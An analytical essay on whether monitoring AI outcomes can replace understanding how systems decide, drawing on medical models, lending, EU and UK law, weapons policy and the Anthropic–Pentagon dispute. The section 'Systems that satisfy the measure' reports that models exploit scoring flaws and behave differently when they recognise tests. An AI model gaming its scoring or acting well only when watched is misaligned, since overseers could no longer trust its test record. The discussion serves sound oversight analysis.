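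Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medicine. A reliable system can justify a doctor's belief that a result is correct, but they call this "necessary but not sufficient" for justifying what she does next. She might have good reason to believe that a particular dose of chemotherapy would shrink a tumour most, but she would still have to ask whether the patient would accept the side effects. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that people who have to act responsibly on a system's results must assess whether the system is trustworthy rather than assume that it is.

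The case for substitution is strongest when limited to the claim that the bank's staff needn't know why the model refused a particular applicant, provided that somebody has good evidence that its decisions are right and enforces limits on those that aren't. Even Buijsman, who wants high-stakes decisions to be explainable, grants part of this. He sees no outcome-based argument for a less accurate but explainable process if an opaque system still produces better results after accounting for all the ways people misuse it.

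The comparison with employees is less favourable to the bank than it first seems, because a single model makes the same mistake in every branch, while two hundred loan officers make different mistakes and some of them notice each other's.

### Right results for the wrong reasons

The best-known counterexample is the model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one set of data, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, scored 0.77. A score of 1 means that a model rates every patient who died as higher-risk than every patient who survived, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers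 nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

The researchers were alarmed by the results of a different method, which produced rules that people could read. One rule contained the misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death. Nobody saw the neural network use this link. The researchers inferred that it must have learned the link because a less accurate method had.

They could have repaired the network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs. But they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received prompt treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The weighted formula had the same fault, but the fault was visible in the formula.

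Their caution proved reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to records of 14,199 of the patients. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says that the old rule-based system had not found the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, though the network had probably learned them too. A team that corrected only the asthma problem would have left the other patterns in place.

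The readable model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so the researchers gave up little or no accuracy by using it. This supports the case for interpretability that *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) makes against London's charge that preferring it to accuracy leads to deaths. But the result comes from one set of medical records, so it doesn't show that readable models will do as well on images or language.

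Testing more varied cases would probably have exposed the patterns for asthma, chest pain and lung disease without anyone looking inside the network. The researchers could have taken a patient's record, changed only whether she has asthma, and checked whether her predicted risk fell. The records had 46 features, so a computer could vary each of them and all 1,035 pairs. This is a good argument for relying on outcomes when a model has a few dozen inputs. Photographs have no such list of features to vary, which is how a wolf classifier's dependence on snow can escape notice.

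Somebody still has to read the results and recognize that asthma shouldn't make pneumonia less dangerous. A doctor would, but she would be judging the considerations behind the predictions, as the understanding-based account requires, even though she learned them from outside the model. More outcome data from the same hospitals wouldn't have helped her, and sending some asthmatic patients home to see how they fared would have been unethical.

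The records could also mislead in a less obvious way. Most patients had no result for a particular blood test, and the readable model gave these patients a lower risk. Doctors had apparently ordered the test mainly for people who looked ill. If a hospital began testing everyone, the model could no longer use a missing result as a sign of good health, even though the disease had not changed.

### What a clean record leaves open

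Suppose the lender tests its model on varied cases and finds no failures. If each case independently has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5% as long as *p* is no more than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications.

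| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The bound is not an estimate of the model's failure rate, which may be zero. But if the model failed once in 10,000 cases, a test of 3,000 cases would still find no failures about 74% of the time.

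The rule can also mislead an organisation that compares a model with people. If the bank's staff made two serious errors in 3,000 cases, their observed rate is 0.67 per thousand. The model made none, but its upper bound is 1 per thousand, so it looks worse if the bank compares that bound with the staff's observed rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods in this way makes assessments incoherent. The bank should compare the two upper bounds or the two observed rates.

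A more serious difficulty is that future cases may not resemble the tests. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software reused code that had worked properly in Ariane 4. The new rocket moved faster sideways, which produced a number too large for the space the program allowed for it. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault. Durán points out that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have found it.

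Durán discusses the case in response to an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who thinks that a single egregious error can destroy our grounds for trusting an algorithm even if it barely changes the average. For example, a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect might pick out an innocent man. Durán proposes running the program again under similar conditions. If the error doesn't recur, it was probably a random glitch, and we can keep trusting the program. If it does recur, the evidence for the program's reliability was flawed. Perhaps that evidence covered only people without surgical masks, in which case we should trust the program only for uncovered faces.

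This is sensible advice for maintaining a program, but it does less to answer Humphreys than Durán suggests. Many trained classifiers always give the same answer for the same photograph, so almost all their errors will recur. We also learn from the procedure whether to believe the next identification, which does not help the man the police have already arrested.

A better reply is to limit the stakes and keep watching. If the worst result of a failure is a $50 refund, 1,000 failures in a million decisions cost at most $50,000. The bank may accept that, but it can't accept the same failure rate if the worst result is a death. Limiting the size of each transaction reduces the damage from failures that nobody has predicted, whatever their cause. More cases without a failure also lower the upper bound on the failure rate, as long as somebody would notice a failure.

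People are not very good at noticing when a system that has long worked well starts to get worse. In an experiment by Nicolas Spatola, which Buijsman describes, a chatbot helped participants solve reasoning puzzles. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they didn't reduce their reliance when the answers got worse. An organisation that intends to keep monitoring a system should therefore use automatic checks and scheduled audits rather than count on its staff to stay alert.

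### Systems that satisfy the measure

All of this assumes that the lender measures what it cares about. A model trained to score well can learn to satisfy the measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. In an extreme case from the Anthropic experiment on written reasoning, a model learned to exploit a scoring flaw almost every time and rarely mentioned it.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in roughly three out of ten attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked. On a broader set of tasks, it did so in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. A model with a low average rate can therefore still exploit the scoring often on tasks where that is easy to do.

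Tests are even less informative if a system behaves differently when it detects one. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes until the test was over. Its engineers did this deliberately, but a language model can behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Researchers found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

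A model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested, though a model that detects a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it. In one of the hacking tests that Anthropic reviewed in 2026, a model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. But if the lender's model, or an agent working for the lender, behaved well only in tests it could recognise, 3,000 test cases without a failure would give no useful upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

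Hidden tests are part of the answer. Independent researchers exposed the problem with Volkswagen's cars by driving them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A bank can likewise test a model by mixing invented applications with real ones. This is fairly easy when the model receives only a few dozen numbers about each applicant, but much harder for an agent that spends hours exploring its surroundings, because every file and website has to look genuine.

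Researchers can also look inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, and found that the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An ordinary test of its outputs would have missed this. Anyone who relies on such work is relying on some understanding of the process, because the outcomes alone were not enough to show that they would stay good. The understanding required is limited. Engineers need to know whether good behaviour depends on recognising tests, but the bank's reviewer doesn't need to know the reasons for each refusal.

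### Wrongs that the results don't show

Sometimes a decision is wrong because of how it was reached. Suppose the lender's model approves 480 of 1,000 applicants in a minority group, which satisfies the rule on equal treatment. But it refused 50 applicants in the group because of their ethnicity, although they would have repaid, and approved 50 others in the group who won't repay. The two mistakes cancel out in the approval rate, so the lender's monitor reports nothing. Krishnan's comparison of outcomes between groups could also miss them, even though the 50 people refused suffered discrimination.

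The lender can do better by changing only an applicant's recorded ethnicity and blocking any decision that changes as a result. It can also keep ethnicity out of the model's inputs. These checks at the boundary of the system deal well with the direct use of ethnicity, but they don't settle what to do about postcodes. A decision may change with the postcode because house prices differ, or because the postcode is a proxy for the ethnicity of the people who live there. The output changes in the same way in either case, so the lender has to investigate what the postcode contributes.

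Withholding the reasons for a decision can also be wrong in itself. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know the rules in advance so they can pursue their goals within them. For example, an applicant who learns that existing debt will count against her can pay off a credit card before she applies. After a decision, people need the reasons so they can get mistakes corrected and hold somebody to account.

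Durán describes a mistake of this kind, though he uses it to discuss reliability. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn as a drug user who shopped around for prescriptions. Her pets' medicines were recorded under her name, which nobody had allowed for when judging the program's reliability. If Kathryn had seen which prescriptions counted against her, she could have cleared up the mistake immediately. So even an organisation that cares only about results has some reason to explain its decisions, because the people affected know facts that its monitoring misses.

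The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the need for explanations on grounds that don't depend on catching mistakes. In Buijsman's summary, AI systems create and intensify power over people, and such power has to meet standards of legitimacy and proper authority. Explanations help people hold that power in check. Good results don't make it legitimate if nobody has to answer to the people it affects. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie similarly argue that a defendant should have a chance to speak even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing him. On this view, Rawls's trial could convict only the guilty and still treat them unjustly.

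One reply is to explain the system rather than each decision. Buijsman describes proposals, including his own, that would have an organisation publish what its system is for, how it measures success, how well the system performs, what biases it has, and whether oversight and appeals work. Voters and customers could use this information to oppose a system that serves them badly. But Buijsman accepts that the information wouldn't let an applicant challenge the reasoning in her own case.

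Checking outcomes alone can't ensure that every refused applicant receives the true reasons for the refusal. Software can check that each letter contains some reasons, but it can't tell from the letter whether they are true. Somebody has to know how the decision was made, unless the lender has a person make the refusals and explain them, as the health insurer did.

### Whose values does the organisation enforce?

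A lender can enforce its values perfectly and still treat people badly, because its values may differ from theirs. Suppose it earns $500 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $10,000 on each one that she doesn't. It breaks even when the chance of default is 500 ÷ 10,500, or about 4.8%, and it refuses anyone riskier. Suppose also that being refused a loan she would have repaid costs a customer $2,000, perhaps in higher rent. If the lender counted that cost too, making a loan that is repaid would be worth $2,500, and the break-even point would rise to 2,500 ÷ 12,500, or 20%.

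Refusing a customer with a 10% chance of default is therefore correct by the lender's figures but a mistake by the broader ones. The broader figures leave out the harm that a default does to the borrower, which could bring the threshold back down. But the lender's monitor would use the lender's figures, so it wouldn't flag the refusal as a possible mistake.

The pneumonia data can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications* says that the link between asthma and lower risk is "not necessarily right or wrong". An insurer could use it to forecast deaths under existing care, but a patient who needs a hospital bed has good reason to object to it.

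The best reply is that understanding the process wouldn't solve this problem. If the bank's directors want to exclude poorer applicants, a perfect explanation would only confirm that the model does what they want. Explicit rules on outcomes may even make the directors' choices easier to challenge, because a customer can dispute a 4.8% threshold more easily than millions of learned weights.

That reply succeeds only if people outside the bank can see the rules and results and have some power to change them. Durán counts joint public assessments of a technology by citizens, policymakers and companies as one kind of evidence for an algorithm's reliability. These could reveal that the bank is ignoring its customers' losses. But a bank can consult its customers and then keep its old threshold, and neither explanations nor monitoring can settle whether it has the authority to do so.

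### When substitution works

Enforcing values on outcomes can replace understanding the process when five conditions hold:

1. **The outcomes are visible.** Somebody can tell a wrong decision from a right one.
2. **They appear soon.** The organisation can learn about a fault before the system repeats it many times.
3. **They are frequent.** There are enough comparable cases to put a useful limit on the rate of failure.
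4. **They are reversible.** The organisation can undo a bad decision or fully compensate for it.
5. **People agree that the outcomes are what matters.** Those affected accept what the organisation measures and have no separate claim to reasons or to a human decision.

These conditions come in degrees, and strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, a bank can take longer to discover a mistake if the mistake is easy to undo. But having many cases can't make up for being unable to see their outcomes, because every undetected failure is recorded as a success.

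| Use | Visible | Soon | Frequent | Reversible | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud alerts | Yes | Minutes to weeks | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| Loan refusals | Rarely | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Weapons | Often not | Varies | Rarely | No | No |
| Agents editing a copy of some code | Mostly | Often | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Agents acting on outsiders | Not reliably | Not reliably | Varies | Often not | No |

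Fraud alerts are the best case for enforcing values on outcomes instead of understanding the process. The customer can quickly clear up a false alarm, and if the bank misses a fraud, she will probably see it on her statement and get her money back. If the bank uses the same score to close her account or report her to the police, a mistake is much harder to undo and she has a stronger claim to an explanation.

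Enforcing values on outcomes fails for loan refusals mainly because the bank doesn't see what would have happened if it had lent the money. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its model refuses. If the model refused 10,000 applicants and the bank lent to 200 of them anyway, and only four defaulted, the default rate would be 2%. That is below the 4.8% break-even point, so the bank would learn that it had been turning away profitable customers. But it might wait years for the answer, and the other 9,800 would still have no reasons for their refusals, so the bank needs somebody who can give and defend those reasons. It has a much better case for relying on outcomes when it automates approvals, since defaults eventually show and few people demand an explanation for getting a loan.

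Weapons do worse on almost every condition. The army may never establish who was in a vehicle it destroyed, and it can't reverse a death. A weapon that completes 300 realistic trials without striking a wrong target could still strike a wrong target in one of every hundred attacks. Limits on place and time help because they keep real use closer to the trials. Defences against incoming missiles over open sea come nearest to meeting the conditions, since there is little else to hit and the crew can often see the result at once. But the Patriot system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 show that a defensive role doesn't remove the danger. People who think a human should decide on each death will also reject the fifth condition, however good the weapon's record.

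The organisation can match its controls to each action a software agent takes. An agent can edit and run a separate copy of a program, which a person can discard if it fails. Checking the results may be enough control for this work, although finding hidden defects takes more than a quick test. The same agent needs more control if it has open internet access and permission to contact strangers, as AISI's delay in noticing its agents' actions showed. The organisation should require approval before actions like these, or learn enough about what drives the agent's behaviour to predict what it will do when nobody is checking.

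## What do laws and military rules demand?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classifies models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A bank that uses such a model therefore can't rely on good outcomes alone. The high-risk category excludes models that detect financial fraud, so the Act already treats a bank's fraud alerts differently from its loan refusals.

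### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mainly addresses the company that supplies a system. The supplier must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Five clauses, quoted here from the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, list what the supplier must enable overseers to do.

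| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowledge of capabilities |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knowledge of her own weaknesses |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Some understanding of the output |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Power to intervene |
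| 4(e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Power to intervene |

The bank's reviewer satisfies clause (a) if she knows that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants and would notice if its refusals suddenly doubled. She doesn't have to know why it refused any particular applicant. This requirement is close to the first half of the tracing condition.

Clause (b) concerns whether she will use her powers well, which isn't part of any of the three accounts of control. Awareness may not be enough for that, since Volvo's test drivers crashed even after explicit instructions about their car's limits.

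Clause (c) is the hardest to classify. Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 0.62. Interpreting this correctly could mean knowing that it is an estimated probability of repayment, or knowing which considerations produced it. The reference to "interpretation tools and methods" suggests the second reading, but the clause mentions them only as an example and only if they are available. A supplier whose opaque model has no trustworthy explanation tool could probably comply by explaining what the score means and how far to rely on it.

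Clauses (d) and (e) both concern intervention but suit different systems. A stop button is useful on a robot. On a lending model, it would prevent further refusals but wouldn't help applicants who had already been refused, so the reviewer relies mostly on (d).

All five clauses apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they require the supplier to enable oversight rather than to ensure that it works. A supplier that gives the reviewer an override has done its part even if she never uses it. Article 26 also requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of wrong refusals that the reviewer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how this leaves anyone checking compliance to choose between checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective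 oversight, and experiments with real overseers, which take much more time and money.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They need to check whether the match is right, not how the system found it. But the rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where the law considers the requirement disproportionate, even though a false match can do some of the most harm in these settings.

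A good record doesn't exempt the supplier from any of these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that Articles 9 to 13 and 15 separately cover matters such as risk management, data quality, transparency and accuracy, while oversight deals in particular with the risks that remain. The Act also doesn't specify how unequal a system's results may be, so the lender that wants no group's approval rate to fall below four-fifths of another's would still have to choose that figure itself.

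None of these duties binds the bank yet. The Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but the Union's amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed that date for particular provisions, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The main exception is the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems for credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. The rules will apply to high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A grace period also covers systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. There is therefore no enforcement of Article 14 to learn from yet.

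### How a good reviewer can cost the applicant his explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, permitted by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

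A person can therefore review a refusal after the applicant objects, or take part before the bank decides. If she plays a meaningful part before the decision, it is no longer solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, explains in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

This gives the bank a reason to employ a reviewer, or to pretend that it has one. European regulators have warned organisations that they can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar idea to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the employees' part was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what they knew or were qualified to judge.

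The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but it guarantees this only for the kind that Article 22 covers. If the bank replaces a token reviewer with a careful one, the applicant gets a better decision but may lose his clearest right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by entitling people to clear explanations of the role certain high-risk systems played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements, whether or not a person made the final choice.

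### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on what an organisation has to explain began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

In an earlier case, about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. That ruling had already dealt with an obvious defence for both companies, that the bureau only calculates scores and the phone operator only reads them.

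An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving the customer neither meaningful information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision didn't know what the company had to tell her, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. For example, it might tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since she couldn't be expected to understand it.

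If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. A country can't rule that trade secrets always come first. The company may keep the algorithm to itself "but must explain it", according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

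This requires an explanation of a single decision, and the words "actually applied" require that explanation to be faithful. A plausible story about her debts wouldn't be enough if the score had really fallen because of her postcode.

The suggestion about different data is easier to comply with. Even with an opaque model, the bureau can change one figure, run the model again and report truthfully that another €200 a month would have got her the contract. But several changes might each have altered the result, and the bureau chooses which to mention. If a different postcode would also have been enough, a statement about her income would be true but would leave out the factor she most needed to know about. A court that takes "actually applied" seriously should ask for more than one favourable example. It is much less clear how a company could meet that standard with a large learned model, because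 the best tools for finding the actual reasons for a model's output are still slow and incomplete.

Draft guidelines from a Dutch regulator, as described by Hogan Lovells, distinguish a general explanation of the decision-making process from a specific one about the individual. Both are meant to let people check their data, ask for human intervention and challenge the result.

### What makes a reviewer's part meaningful

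The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is the fullest official answer. The regulator put it out for consultation in March and finalised it in July. It is written for people who design or carry out review processes. The regulator says it isn't a checklist, since not all of its questions suit every process.

The regulator says a reviewer should have at least "a general understanding of how an algorithm arrives at its results". It reasons that a reviewer without this understanding would have to redo the whole assessment to know how much weight to give the output. Its questions for organisations go a little further, and include whether reviewers know which factors the algorithm considers and what data it used, but none requires reviewers to know how much each factor counted in a particular refusal. Where a decision needs both medical and technical expertise, a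 team can divide the work.

The reviewer must also be free to consider factors that the algorithm can't take into account. An algorithm may flag a misplaced comma in an amount as a sign of fraud, or an empty address field as concealment when the person has a protected address. In another of the regulator's examples, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. The reviewer can correct these mistakes without learning anything about the software, because she has information about the case that the software lacks.

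Reviewers need more than formal authority. In one example from the guidance, a manager receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown her how to correct the system. Other reviewers may have the right to overrule an algorithm but expect punishment if they turn out to be wrong, or may have a daily quota that leaves them no time. The regulator also describes an insurance intermediary who tells designers and reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Those reviewers might understand the system well and have full technical control over it, but their instructions would defeat the purpose of human review.

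To stop review from becoming routine, the regulator suggests mixing in cases that the algorithm did not select and having people decide some cases without it. An organisation can then compare decisions made with and without the algorithm, which comes closer to measuring what a reviewer contributes than anything in Article 14.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), doesn't think a human reviewer can make every automated system acceptable. In advice from October 2024, it wrote that automated decisions must themselves take account of people's interests and always be explainable to those affected. Organisations that use algorithms to select people for closer checks should also investigate the risk of discrimination in advance and reassess it periodically. This duty concerns outcomes and applies in addition to human review.

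### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Article 22 to let organisations make solely automated decisions more widely. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People still have the right to receive information about a decision, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths and LOTI, London's technology office for local government, advises that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

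The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, examined this standard in a report of 14 September 2026. According to Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, it concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

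This standard mostly requires understanding the applicant's case. A reviewer who read the file and formed her own opinion before looking at the score would have an independent view, even if she didn't understand the model's reasons. She would also need time to read the file, which is why Crick, a government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that she must have permission and practical power to act on her judgement before it is too late.

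The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants Parliament to strengthen the safeguards on automated decisions and to require that people be told when a system that could significantly affect them is in use, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). Its proposed AI Bill might also require high-risk systems to be approved before release. The committee objects in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the law now places responsibility mainly on those who use a system rather than those who design it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was less worried. It told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

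The government has so far accepted none of these recommendations. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for a reply passed without any commitments.

The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is across the economy, and the finding came from a review, not a penalty or a court judgment.

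### Judgement over the use of force

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American military policy uses this phrase rather than "meaningful human control". The directive neither requires a person to approve each target nor bans weapons that choose targets themselves.

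The directive relies instead on tests and limits. The department must test a weapon in realistic conditions to establish that it works as expected, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should break off or request further instructions. Trained operators must be able to easily understand its controls and know how to switch its functions on and off. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defences against attacks on ships and bases don't need this review if operators supervise them.

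So the commander needs to know what the weapon can do and to set suitable limits, much as Wood recommends, but she doesn't need to know why it classified a particular vehicle as a tank. The directive's weakness is the word "appropriate", which lets the department's own officials, who also write the directive and can change it, decide how much judgement is required. Outsiders can't appeal to a treaty or court ruling that defines what the word requires.

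The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those that directly target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes binding limits on what kinds of target they may attack, how long and over what area they may operate, and in what situations people may use them. It also wants humans to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

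Only some of these rules are about control. The first prohibition requires knowledge of a weapon's capabilities and effects, and the restrictions are forms of intervention, mostly in advance. But the ban on targeting people would apply even to a weapon that its commander understood perfectly and could stop at any moment.

The scope of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on what people must be able to predict. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. If that counted as unpredictable, the ban would cover nearly every autonomous weapon. The ICRC's separate restrictions make sense only if some uncertainty is acceptable, and states are likely to disagree about how much.

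International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and gives a partial answer. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Someone has to make these judgements, and she can't if she has no idea what the weapon will do after its release. But she doesn't need to know exactly which tank it will hit if it is used in a stretch of desert where there are only tanks.

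### The Geneva talks in November 2026

Diplomats combined the two camps' terms to find wording that both could accept. The 2025 drafts of the UN's group of governmental experts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", along with limits on targets and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. The compromise leaves open how much control is enough, as "meaningful" did in 2013. According to Anews, the group reached consensus in 2026 on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding.

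That question went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of the year. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

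Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Support is wider in the General Assembly, where 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in October, but a vote there doesn't bind any state to a treaty. For now, no treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons, and no court can enforce the experts' text.

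### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In early 2026, a contract dispute raised the question of who may set limits on a military's use of AI. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the Department of Defense but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use the model for all lawful purposes.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He agreed that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. But he wrote that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and argued that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible. Sean Parnell, the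 department's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate the terms on which it made operational decisions.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he was designating the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California suspended the measures after finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether a supplier or the armed forces should choose the permitted uses.

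The two sides' statements about weapons were closer than the quarrel suggests. Both said that people should stay involved, and Directive 3000.09 already required human judgement. They disagreed about who could guarantee human involvement. The department can relax its own policy, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a limit in the contract.

The department's best argument is that commanders have an authority companies lack, because commanders answer to the public through elected officials. Company executives also can't see the whole of a classified operation, so a restriction that seems sensible to them might endanger soldiers in a situation they didn't foresee. If every supplier added its own conditions, a commander might not know in the middle of an operation what her tools wouldn't do.

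Anthropic's argument is stronger for weapons than this reply allows, because it concerned what the model could reliably do, and a supplier may know more about that than its customer. The tracing condition requires someone who understands the model's capabilities, has authority over its use and will answer for the result. The supplier had much of the knowledge, while the department had the authority and the responsibility. The department could meet the condition by testing the model thoroughly itself, and the supplier's judgement would then carry less weight.

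The surveillance part of the dispute concerned whose values the system should serve, so testing wouldn't settle it. The objection would remain even if a model were excellent at surveillance. A law passed by Congress would have more authority to settle the question than a company's policy or a department's.

### Who has to know what

Most of these rules require the person in charge to know what a system can do. Any reasons they require for individual decisions must go to the person affected.

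| Rule or proposal | What the person in charge must know | What she must be able to do | What the affected person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The system's capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output | Override the output and halt the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, in some cases |
| GDPR, after the 2025 ruling | Enough to reconsider the decision | Intervene when the person asks | Which personal data counted, and how |
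| Dutch guidance | In general, how the algorithm reaches results | Overrule it, with enough time and without fear of punishment | An explanation, under separate guidelines |
| UK committee's standard | Enough to reach an independent view | Scrutinise the outcome properly | Notice that AI is in use, and a way to challenge the decision |
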